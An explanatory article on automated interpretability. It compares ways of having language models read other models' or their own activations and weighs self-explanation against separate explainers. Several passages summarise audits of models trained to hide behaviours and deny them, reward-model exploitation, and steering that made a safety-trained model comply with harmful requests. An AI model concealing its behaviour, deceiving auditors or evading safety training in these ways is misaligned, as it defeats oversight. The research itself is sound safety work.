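# Separating explainer models from explained models in automated interpretability

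## How a language model can be made to read activations

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain the inner workings of neural networks, which researchers otherwise do by hand. Some of this work explains activations, the numbers a language model computes as it turns an input into an output. A researcher runs a *target model* on some text, records its activations, and feeds them to an *explainer model*, which describes them in words or answers questions about them. The explainer can be the target itself, a retrained copy of the target, or an unrelated model. Which is best is an open question. A model that explains itself already uses the representations it has to read, while a separate explainer keeps the task of reading activations away from the model that people use.

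### What there is to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, has 48 layers, and each activation has 1,600 numbers.

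A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. The running total is the *residual stream*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a communication channel that all parts of the model share. In simplified form, the vector at layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each token's vector by itself. Since every layer only adds something, vectors from different layers tend to have a similar format. Most of what follows depends on this.

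The older tool for reading activations is the *probe*, a small classifier that uses an activation to predict one property of the text, such as whether a review is positive. Probes take little compute, but someone has to choose each property in advance. A probe's success also shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the model may never use it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a *feature* and ideally stands for one recognisable concept. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries of about 131,000 features per layer for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model whose activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each feature is a vector of the same length, so an explainer can take it as input just as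 it takes an activation. Many features also come with written labels, which makes them useful for training explainers.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to retrain a model with relatively little computation. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only ones trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), that means training about 524,000 numbers while 16.8 million stay frozen. A removable set of added numbers like this is called an *adapter*, and switching it off restores the original model.

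### From single tokens to sentences

The *logit lens* was the first method to turn a whole activation into words with the model's own machinery, and it produced them one at a time. GPT-2 makes its prediction by multiplying the vector from the last layer by a matrix, which yields a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied the same matrix to vectors from the middle layers and reported the results in *interpreting GPT*. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones gave better guesses. For instance, after the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" at one stage before becoming the correct "oregressive".

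According to the post, an activation probably also holds information that scores over tokens cannot show. Another weakness, Barez and colleagues point out, is that the method assumes a vector from the middle of the network is already in the format the output matrix requires.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 in whole sentences. A neuron produces one number per token, its activation. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each, and writes a short account of what makes the neuron fire. To test this explanation, GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, using only the explanation to predict its activations on text. The explanation's score measured how closely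 the predictions matched the real activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations in two ways: whether a neuron fires on all and only the strings that its explanation picks out, and whether intervening on the neuron changes the model's behaviour as the explanation implies. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

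The two models had little contact in this work. GPT-4 received GPT-2's activations as numerals typed into a prompt and never took in a vector from GPT-2. This is workable for a neuron, which has one number per token. It would hardly work for a full activation, because the meaning of a 4,096-number vector lies mostly in its direction and few of the numbers mean much alone.

### The insertion step

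A researcher can give a language model an activation vector directly, without turning it into text. The model converts every input token into a vector before processing it, so the researcher can replace a token's vector with one from elsewhere and let the computation continue. Nearly all current designs do this.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, set the procedure out in full (Patchscopes, a method from the same months, works along similar lines). It takes two runs of the model:

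1. The target processes the text of interest in the ordinary way, and the researcher saves the activation at one layer and one token.
2. The explainer processes a second prompt, which holds a placeholder and a request, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message". At a chosen early layer, the researcher overwrites the vector at [X] with the saved activation.
3. The explainer writes its answer token by token as usual, with the saved activation held in place throughout.

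The prompt presents the activation as if it were a message, and the model's answer is the explanation. The activation can be inserted at a different layer from the one it came from. Chen and colleagues usually inserted activations at the third layer of their 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whatever their original layer, because they hypothesized that the residual stream has the same format at every layer.

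Later work varies the details, and some of these turn out to matter a good deal. One is the length of the inserted vector. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, note that a small change of scale can produce a fluent explanation with no basis in the activation. Another is whether to replace the placeholder's vector or add to it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add, using the rule

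h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the explainer's own vector at the placeholder and v the inserted one. The rule first shrinks or stretches v to the length of h, so that activations from any source arrive at a comparable size. They had tried replacement, and found that during training the vectors at the placeholder positions swelled before they reached the point of insertion: twentyfold when they inserted after the first layer, and a hundred-thousandfold when they inserted after the second.

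### One activation in five designs

For example, the target model could be Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and its input could be "Paris is the capital of". The activation could be the one at "is", about halfway up the layers, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Li and colleagues use the same sentence to illustrate a different experiment, in which they swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of" and check whether the model's answer changes from France to Italy.

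Attention in such a model uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation vector at "is" depends on "Paris is" and on nothing later. A correct explanation might mention Paris, France, or that a description of a city probably comes next. An explanation that includes "the capital of" is at best describing an expectation, because those words played no part in producing the vector.

The designs below run from the least separate to the most.

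Llama-3.1-8B can read its own activation using the same weights that produced it, with no further training. The vector from "is" goes in at the placeholder, either unchanged or multiplied by a constant, and the model follows the request to repeat or summarise the message. The basic forms of SelfIE and Patchscopes work this way.

**Same weights plus an adapter.** Here too Llama reads its own activation, but the vector first passes through a small learned function. The simplest version that Pepper and colleagues found to work well is f(h) = αh + b, where the number α scales the activation h and the vector b shifts the result, for a total of 4,097 trained numbers. They train α and b on labeled vectors so that the model assigns high probability to the right label. The vector αh + b then enters the placeholder, where an ordinary word embedding would go, and the model's eight billion weights don't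 change.

The explainer can be a fine-tuned copy, which starts out identical to Llama-3.1-8B and is then trained further. The standard example is the Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which build on an earlier method called LatentQA. They were trained on other models, but the same method works here. The prompt would give the layer number, then a question mark as a placeholder, then a question in plain English, perhaps "Which city is this text about?" The target's vector from "is" is added after the explainer's second layer, using the addition rule above. Training changes a rank-64 LoRA adapter on all the explainer's linear layers, and the target stays frozen.

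Other explainers made from copies of the target model differ mainly in what they are trained to do. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises one such design, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the target. The first turns an activation into text, and the second turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

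A model with an adapter and a fine-tuned copy differ only in degree, since the oracle also consists of the original weights with something added, but the difference is large. A rank-64 adapter on all the linear layers of a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B has about 168 million numbers, some forty thousand times as many as Pepper and colleagues train in α and b. It also sits inside the network, where it changes how the explainer processes every token of the prompt, while α and b change only the vector on its way in. Karvonen and colleagues also made an oracle from Claude Haiku 3.5 by retraining all of its weights instead of using LoRA, and that oracle is clearly a fine-tuned copy.

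A different model can read the target's activations through a learned projection. Suppose Llama-3.1-70B is to read the 8B target's activation from "is". That activation has 4,096 numbers, while the 70B model's own vectors have 8,192, so it does not fit. Even if the sizes matched, its directions would mean something else in the 70B model. Li and colleagues therefore use a matrix to convert target vectors into explainer vectors, with a separate matrix for each layer of the target. At these sizes, each matrix has about 33.6 million entries. The converted vector enters the explainer at the embedding layer. Training changes the matrix and the explainer together, while the target stays frozen. The matrix can start from random numbers or from a fit on ordinary text, which brings the converted vector for a token close to the vector that the 70B model computes for that token.

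**Different model behind a concept bottleneck.** The last design limits what may pass between the two models. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder compares the activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. It keeps the 16 that match most strongly and builds a new vector from them. Only this vector reaches the decoder, which answers questions. If none of the 16 concepts for "is" relates to Paris, the decoder can produce "Paris" only by inference from those concepts or by luck. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit a particular answer. The encoder and decoder are first trained together to predict how passages of web text continue. The encoder is then frozen too, and only the decoder is trained to answer questions.

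In the published version, the decoder is a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter, so the narrow channel separates the two much more than their weights do. An unrelated model could be used instead, since the encoder's last step could produce vectors of another length, but that would be a variant of what Huang and colleagues built.

### Whose weights, and which training

"Separate" has meant two things so far. It can refer to which weights read the activations: the target's own, a slightly or heavily modified version of them, or another model's. It can also refer to whether anyone has trained the *deployed model*, the one that users or software agents run, to read activations.

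None of the five designs trains the deployed model. With Activation Oracles, Karvonen and colleagues switch off the fine-tuned adapter whenever they run the target, so the activations they collect come from the unaltered model. Pepper and colleagues object that fine-tuning methods, including Activation Oracles, "alter the model being interpreted", but the training alters the interpreter, not the target. They are right that the two models are then no longer identical.

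Karvonen and colleagues present their oracle as a model explaining its own activations, by which they mean that the oracle and the model it explains share an architecture and a starting point. Li and colleagues more carefully acknowledge in a footnote that tuning only the explainer while holding the target fixed is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they still use "self-explaining" in a looser sense. Some authors therefore count a fine-tuned copy as self-explanation, while others consider it tampering with the target.

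In the Paris example, when the oracle's adapter is off, the target computes the same vector at "is" as it would if no oracle had ever been trained. Users are therefore interacting with a model that has no training in reading activations, even though its explainer shares nearly all of its weights. If the developer instead ships the model with the adapter permanently on, the explainer's weights are unchanged and would produce the same explanation from the old vector at "is". But the deployed model has now been trained to put activations into words, and its own activation at "is" will have shifted as well.

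This sixth arrangement is plausible. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to explain their own internal computations when users ask. Such a model and a fine-tuned copy might read the activation at "is" equally well, since both had the same training from the same starting point, but only one of them would be answering users' questions.

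## The case for a model that explains itself

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) argues for letting the deployed model answer questions about its own workings. Her optimism rests partly on the results of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper on which she is first author. Her essay starts with the success of ChatGPT, which used a simple chat window to bring the public technology that was mostly years old by 2022. She argues that interpretability tools have also improved a great deal, but ordinary users never notice because the tools need experts to run them and work on models far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

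Li's running example is a model that helps with medical diagnosis and concludes that a patient has acid reflux. The user should be able to ask why in the same conversation and get an answer that reflects what actually produced the diagnosis. Current models will answer that question, but nothing guarantees that the answer is true, so Li wants developers to train models to explain themselves accurately.

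### What counts as introspection

Li's practical definition combines self-consistency, causality and privileged access. She doesn't think a model has to be conscious or self-aware to meet it.

Self-consistency means that the model accurately describes its own behaviour and internal mechanisms. For example, if a diagnostic model tends to adopt whatever the user suggests, it should report that the user's suggestion influenced the diagnosis.

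Causality means that the description and the thing described change together. If further training makes the model less inclined to agree with users, its description of itself should change to match. Li would also like the reverse to hold, so that training the model to say it ignores users' suggestions would make it ignore them. She concedes in a footnote that some kinds of training may break the mechanism, and that a model could still count as introspective if that happened.

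A model M1 has privileged access if it explains itself better than another model M2 explains it, when both have the same resources and M2 can see M1's inputs and outputs. M1 doesn't show privileged access by running itself on altered inputs and reporting the results, because M2 could run M1 in the same way and report them just as well.

Li then places trained explainers on an axis from *extrospective* to *introspective*, according to how much privileged access they have. Sparse autoencoders and predictive concept decoders are at the extrospective end, explainers that share the target's architecture or starting weights are in between, and a model that reasons directly about itself is at the introspective end. Li puts concept decoders at the extrospective end because they use a completely different architecture from the target, which is a little odd, since the published decoder is a copy of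 the target with an adapter. Researchers can't place a design on the axis from shared weights alone, because they have to measure its privileged access.

Li's claim that introspective methods outperform extrospective ones at the same scale is also true by definition, because a method that doesn't outperform them doesn't count as introspective. Li acknowledges this and says the real question is whether models can achieve privileged access on the explanations people care about, and she thinks they can.

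### Why the model itself should do it

Li's most concrete argument is efficiency. A model has direct access to all of its own computations, while an external explainer has only what it is given, which may be a single activation. The external explainer must also learn how the target's representations correspond to its own, a step that a model explaining itself can skip. A model should therefore need fewer training examples to explain itself than to explain another model. Li cites early experiments, including her own, in which models explained themselves better than other models could, most clearly when training data was scarce. She expects this advantage to extend to most kinds of explanation, but says that researchers still have to establish it.

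She also hopes that a model's skills will combine. Language models trained on many tasks at once sometimes acquire abilities that none of the tasks taught. A model that can use language, reason and describe a few aspects of itself might likewise answer questions about itself that nobody trained it on, perhaps by working through them step by step. This would help because some kinds of label take a lot of resources to produce.

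Li's other main argument is ease of use. Users could ask the model follow-up questions, correct misunderstandings and choose the level of detail, from a named neuron to a plain summary. She admits that developers could build a chat interface on top of an external explainer, but worries that the chatbot and the explainer would then give different accounts of the chatbot's thinking, which would be awkward and would undermine trust in the chatbot. This is a reasonable worry for a product, but it seems to be a reason for an auditor to prefer a separate explainer, since such disagreements are what an auditor would most want to know about.

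Li adds that a model that describes itself faithfully would be easier to control. For example, users could tell it to stop using a patient's gender, and it could change its procedure. That depends on training the model's behaviour to match its explanations, which raises other problems. She doesn't expect self-explaining models to replace other interpretability research, which would still have to supply the training labels and check the results.

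### Reading activations without training

Early methods such as SelfIE relied on the more modest idea that a model can already describe its own activations if someone inserts them in the right place. One danger is that the model takes a small hint from the activation and fills in the rest itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might contain all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the rest coming from the model's tendency to continue text.

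They deal with this by giving every word of the explanation a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | earlier words, nothing inserted)

A high score means the word depends on the activation. A word the model would have produced anyway, given the words before it, scores close to zero.

The researchers tested accuracy with TextWorld, a program that generates small text-based games. They had the target read a description of a series of actions and took its activation at the last mention of an object. The model then had to choose between a true and a false statement about that object's state. It chose correctly in 60 to 80% of cases, with better results from later layers. This roughly matched a probe trained on 100 examples, which is respectable for a method with no training, but guessing would give about 50%.

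Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, put this kind of method into a general form. Let h(ℓ, i) be the target's activation at layer ℓ and position i. A patchscope overwrites one vector in the explainer:

h̄(ℓ\*, i\*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

The researcher chooses the explainer, the prompt it reads, the position i\* and layer ℓ\* where the activation goes in, and a function f that may transform the activation first. (Confusingly, the paper's term for the explainer is "target model".) Many older methods are special cases of this setup. The logit lens, for example, leaves the activation unchanged and inserts it at the last layer of the same model.

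One of their experiments shows what longer descriptions add. The target, Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, read "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the researchers took the activation at the final word from each of the early layers. The explainer's prompt contained three examples of a name followed by a description, then a placeholder for the activation. With activations from the first two layers, the explainer described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 it named Diana and gave her dates. The target seems to assemble the name gradually, bringing in words from further back at each layer.

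Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared the method with probes on twelve kinds of fact, using GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Given an activation for a company, a patchscope recovered the name of its chief executive 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe. Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on six of the twelve tasks and significantly worse on one. However, the scoring favored the patchscope, which passed if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, while the probe was scored on a single answer. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

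Once the activation is in the explainer, nothing more can leak in from the target's prompt, but the explainer's remaining layers can add knowledge of their own. If the activation contains "Paris" and the explanation mentions the Seine, that detail may come entirely from the explainer. The method therefore shows what someone can decode from an activation with the explainer's help, which may be more than the activation itself contains.

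The method that did most to popularise self-reading also allows a different model to do the reading, and a more capable model from the same family sometimes does it better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna to read activations from the 7-billion-parameter version, with a learned map between the two. The resulting descriptions were generally better than the smaller model's descriptions of its own activations. In the Pythia family, the larger model was worse at reading activations to begin with, and switching to it helped less.

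### Training only the way in

Untrained methods are sensitive to scale. To fix this, Pepper and colleagues trained their small map, αh + b, while leaving the model frozen. They trained it on vectors with known descriptions. Some are sparse autoencoder features with labels that an earlier language model wrote. Others come from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, they subtracted the average activation over all topics from the model's activation, which leaves roughly what is specific to that topic.

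For their main result, Pepper and colleagues scored labels for features in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They had a model write texts that fit each label and counted how many of those texts activated the feature. Their best adapter, which adds a low-rank matrix to the basic map, scored 69.7%. The labels it was trained on scored 50.0%, and the untrained method scored 48.1%. But the adapter made six different attempts at labelling each feature, while the 50.0% comes from six copies of one label. When the researchers added five paraphrases of each original label, the score rose to 60.4%, which seems the fairer comparison. Another test measured how well a label helps to recognise texts that activate the feature. On that test, the adapters also beat the original labels in the 70-billion-parameter model, but in the 8-billion-parameter model the best adapter only tied with them.

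The adapter can produce more accurate labels than the ones it was trained on because each training label is a noisy guess about one feature, and fitting thousands of them at once averages out many of the errors. A fitted line can be more accurate than its data points for the same reason. In one case, the original label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared, and only 2% of the texts written from it activated the feature. The adapter's label was "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and all of the texts written from it activated the feature. The untrained method had described the same feature as a small hill or mound of earth. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, but they found dozens of others in the smaller model.

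The vector b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in validation loss, which measures how well the adapter predicts labels held back from training. Because b is the same for every activation, it can't carry information about any particular one. When given a vector of zeros, the adapter produces generic descriptions in the style of its training labels. Much of what it learns is therefore what a label looks like. The rest of the adapter also matters, since a version with a full matrix in place of α picked out the right Wikipedia topic first in 94% of cases, against about 1% without training, and no fixed vector could do that.

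The most interesting application is to reasoning that the model never writes down. Asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens" without naming Plato. To test whether descriptions of its activations would include the missing name, Pepper and colleagues took 500 such questions and produced ten descriptions of the activation at every layer and token. At least one description contained the name for 91% of questions with the adapter, and for 56% without it. Where both methods found the name, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained it, although many of the others came from places where the model could not yet have worked it out. A reader who didn't already suspect Plato would have to search through many descriptions that don't mention him.

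Freezing the model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Pepper and colleagues trained small Activation Oracles, with rank-4 LoRA adapters, on the same data. The oracles identified 81.6% of topics, compared with 82.9% for the frozen model. On features, the oracles scored 62.3% and the frozen model scored 59.2%.

### An adapter that reports behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can describe the habits it picked up in fine-tuning, which is a broader subject than a single activation. Companies and their customers often fine-tune models, and the result can have habits that nobody intended or that someone has hidden.

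Their method starts from a base model M, usually Llama-3.3-70B. From it they make several hundred fine-tuned models, each with a known behaviour. One adds fresh mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks. They then train a single LoRA adapter, A, to work on all of them. At each step they pick some of the models, attach A, ask about unusual behaviour, and adjust A to make the correct description more likely:

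loss = −log P(correct description | question, model i with A attached)

The fine-tuned models stay frozen. A is the same for all of them, so it can't store the answer for any one model and has to draw it from that model's own weights.

After this first stage, the adapter still reports made-up behaviours, so Shenoy and colleagues add a round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They run the adapter on models held back from the first stage, and another language model grades each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. The preferred report in a pair must score at least 7, and the rejected report must score at least 2 points lower. Other pairs use the true description as the preferred answer and a description of an unrelated behaviour as the rejected one.

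The researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as promoting a country's interests or opposing AI regulation, and were trained to deny them when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model with a given tool and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the tools, such as Activation Oracles, that examine a model's internals. When the researchers attached the adapter and asked the models directly, 50 of the 56 correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time.

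This is strong evidence that the approach is useful, but allowing ten guesses per model favours a tool that raises false alarms, which are this one's main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues report that on models without the trained behaviours, the adapter still tends to describe behaviours from its training set, especially when attached to the base model. On a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (the system that scores answers during training), the adapter brought out 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal behind them.

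On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer performed 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Shenoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model already has the information and needs only a small adjustment to express it, which fits the large role of the single vector b in Pepper and colleagues' results. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection in the strict sense, which would require checking whether a different model with the same training could have made the same reports.

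### Labels that go stale

None of these methods changes the weights of the deployed model. SelfIE requires no training, Patchscopes trains at most a map between vectors, and Pepper and colleagues' adapter sits in front of the model. An introspection adapter sits inside the network, but an auditor can attach it while questioning the model and remove it afterwards. The efficiency Li hopes for may therefore be achievable without changing the deployed model.

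Her argument from ease of use is different, because a frozen model can't describe its own activations in ordinary conversation unless someone builds machinery to extract them and put them back in. For the model to do this unaided, the developer has to train it. This raises Li's main technical difficulty, which is that training a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it is learning may stop being true.

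Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A when the prompt contains the hint "A", and with B otherwise. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After some training on explanations like this, the model might answer B in both cases, which would make the label false. Li's three options are to produce new labels continuously, produce them at intervals, or keep the old ones and hope that behaviour doesn't shift too much. New labels take a lot of compute to produce, and some aren't worth producing because a model could learn to predict them without examining itself. For instance, "Paris" obviously matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of".

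Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a group that includes Li, found that the old labels can work surprisingly well. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. All the labels described the model as it was before training. They combined two aims in the training loss:

loss = −log P(old label | question) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

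The KL term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. With λ = 1, the model still drifted somewhat. Guo and colleagues then compared its explanations with both its old and its new behaviour.

The explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old, even though no label had described the new behaviour. On the questions with hints, they matched the current model about 88% of the time and the original about 79%. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgments that depended on whose story the model thought it was reading, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh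 copy of the original model to explain the drifted one, and it reached only 78.5%.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt's run into another's. This shifted the model's answer and its explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.20 in the model before training. The training appears to connect the explanation to the computation that produces the answer. They also mixed in conversations written to be warm and empathetic, which make models more sycophantic, and the explanations tracked that shift too.

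This happens only under certain conditions, and the account of them is still untidy:

- Something has to hold behaviour in place. With λ = 0 the effect reversed, and the explanations fitted the old model better. A λ of about 0.005 was enough to bring it back.
- The labels have to stay roughly right. When Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted them, the effect appeared if at least 70% agreed with the model's current behaviour. At 60% the explanations collapsed.
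- With LoRA, the adapter has to be large. The effect was missing at ranks up to 80 and appeared at 96.
- Behaviour has to vary. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whoever is asking, gives almost identical labels and learns to repeat them.

In their conference abstract, Guo and colleagues present similarity between labels and behaviour as the deciding condition, and conclude that developers need not keep refreshing labels. They are more guarded in the full paper. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its labels, which should have weakened the effect but strengthened it. Labels taken entirely from a Llama model also worked, although the trained Qwen model behaved like Llama only about 55% of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 70%, unless the threshold depends on the learning rate, which was five times higher in the experiment that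 produced the 70% figure. The Llama labels did, however, lower accuracy from 88% to 69%.

For explainers that read activations, the larger gap is that these experiments concern behaviour. Each model learned to predict how its answer would change on one kind of task, which might use some of the same machinery as answering. Describing the vector at layer 16 has no such obvious link to what the model does when it answers. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) comes closer, because it trains a single model to report its own neuron activations and attention weights. Adding interventions during training made these reports more accurate, especially on data unlike the training set. The training carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers it had left out. At this level of detail, the skills have not yet combined as Li hopes, and a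 developer would have to train the model on every part it was supposed to report on.

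## The case for a distinct explainer model

If the explainer is a separate model, the target stays frozen while the explainer trains, so labels for the target's activations stay accurate. This matters most for safety audits. A developer's tests before release apply only to the weights it tested, so if it later trains the model to read activations, it has to test the model again. With a separate explainer, the developer can release the same model that the auditors examined.

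The developer can also retrain the explainer on better data or change its design without changing the model people use. The developer can keep the explainer private too, which may be wise if, as some researchers fear, a deployed model that can read activations might learn to control its own.

A separate explainer also means that auditors don't have to rely on the target's account of itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) considers the alternative of asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether the conversation it just had was a test. The model can then go back over the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time, or it may lie. The paper's explainer receives a single activation, which leaves less room for fresh inferences, and its training rewards it for capturing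 what that activation contains, so it may report honestly even where the target wouldn't.

The argument from honesty is weaker than the others. Most explainers start as copies of the model they explain, so if that model is deceptive, the explainer starts with the same dispositions. Any greater honesty has to come from the explainer's separate training, and the four main methods differ mostly in what that training consists of.

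### Questions with known answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, also called latents. Nobody knows the right answers, because nobody can read an activation directly. Pan and colleagues get around this by putting chosen information in the prompt and asking about that.

OpenAI's o1-preview model first writes several thousand *controls*, which are instructions that give an assistant a goal, a persona or some information. One tells the assistant to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris. The model then expands each control into a short dialogue. For that control, a user hesitates over setting ambitious goals, and the assistant replies that it surpassed its own last goal without breaking a sweat. Finally, the model writes questions and answers about the dialogue. Some describe the control, while others need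 a little reasoning, such as how the assistant would talk about past difficulties (with superiority and ease). This produces 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 are about goals, 3,359 are about personas and 8,703 are about information in the prompt.

The target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the dialogue, and Pan and colleagues collect its activations at layer 15. The decoder is a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter. It receives the activations at its input layer, followed by the question, and training minimises

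loss = −log P(answer | activations, question)

If the decoder always had the activations from the control, it could repeat the instruction more or less word for word. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the activations from the user's message or from the rest of the dialogue. These still carry traces of the control, because attention brings information forward from earlier tokens. The decoder has to learn to detect hubris, for example, from the activations of a message about goals.

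Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write the assistant's replies because the target didn't always follow its instructions. The labels therefore describe how a model given those instructions should behave, which may not be how the target would behave. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training without true labels for the activations could teach the decoder to hallucinate.

The most striking test gave the target a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder received activations only from the user's side of the conversation, while GPT-4 received the full text, including the target's replies. On a list of 25 scientists, the decoder's accuracy in identifying the persona was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. On an easier list that mixed scientists, politicians and fictional characters, it was 2.7 points higher. SelfIE, which uses no training, scored more than 75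 points below the decoder on both lists. In one dialogue the target mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, but the decoder's answer referred to information theory, which points to Shannon. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage without the activations, but they are worth reading because they held information that the text didn't.

The decoder also did well at recovering facts, such as an athlete's sport from an activation for the athlete's name. Its accuracy averaged about 70% over six kinds of fact, against 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. The comparison with probes is shaky because Pan and colleagues took the probes' scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who used a different model. The decoder may also need only the name from the activation, since it learned in its own training that LeBron James plays basketball.

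Pan and colleagues can also run the decoder in reverse. They choose a question and a desired answer, work out how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely, and adjust the target's weights accordingly. Steering a safety-trained model towards a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist made it comply with all 30 harmful requests and produce hazardous material in response to 26 of 30 harmless ones. So a separate explainer leaves the target unchanged only if its owner chooses not to use it this way. This is a further reason not to publish an explainer, although Pan and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning is a simpler way to misuse a model.

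### A million examples

Karvonen and colleagues kept this basic design for their Activation Oracles but trained them on much more varied data, about a million examples. Only 64,000 of these come from LatentQA. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, 48,000 from each. These questions cover things like whether a review is positive, whether a statement is true and what tense a verb is in.

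The remaining 600,000 examples need no labels because the passage contains the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues run the target on a passage from the web or a chat log and collect one activation or several in a row. The oracle then has to produce the tokens that came just before or just after, working from the activations without seeing the passage. Any text can be used, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. However, the task rewards the oracle for recovering nearby text, which is not the same as insight into the target's reasoning.

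Even so, training on text prediction seems to help with other questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. The first was trained only on labelled questions, while 60% of the second's examples were text prediction. The second did better on most tests, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. Training took little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

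The main tests were four auditing tasks from earlier research. Each used a model fine-tuned to have a secret or a bad habit. The oracles had trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning.

- **Taboo.** Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word but never say it. Karvonen and colleagues demanded the word from the model, took its activations as it was about to reply, and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.
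- **User gender.** These models tailor their answers to the user's gender and deny knowing it. The oracle beat all earlier methods.
- **Secret Side Constraint.** Here a Llama model follows an encoded instruction and conceals it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best interpretability tool, but a prompting trick did better than either. It had the model itself complete a user's message that began along the lines of "The secret is".
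- **Misalignment.** Six models had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and an AI agent used its descriptions to work out what had changed. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing technique. A score of 2 means that it found the topic but not that the advice was bad.

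In its summary of the work, Anthropic claims state-of-the-art results on three of the four tasks, counting the tie on misalignment. That was a good result in December 2025, particularly because the earlier methods needed several steps and tuning for each task, while the oracle usually needed one question. But the oracle is still a weak detector, since it finds only one secret word in five. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that it answers even when its confidence is low, because they never trained it to express uncertainty.

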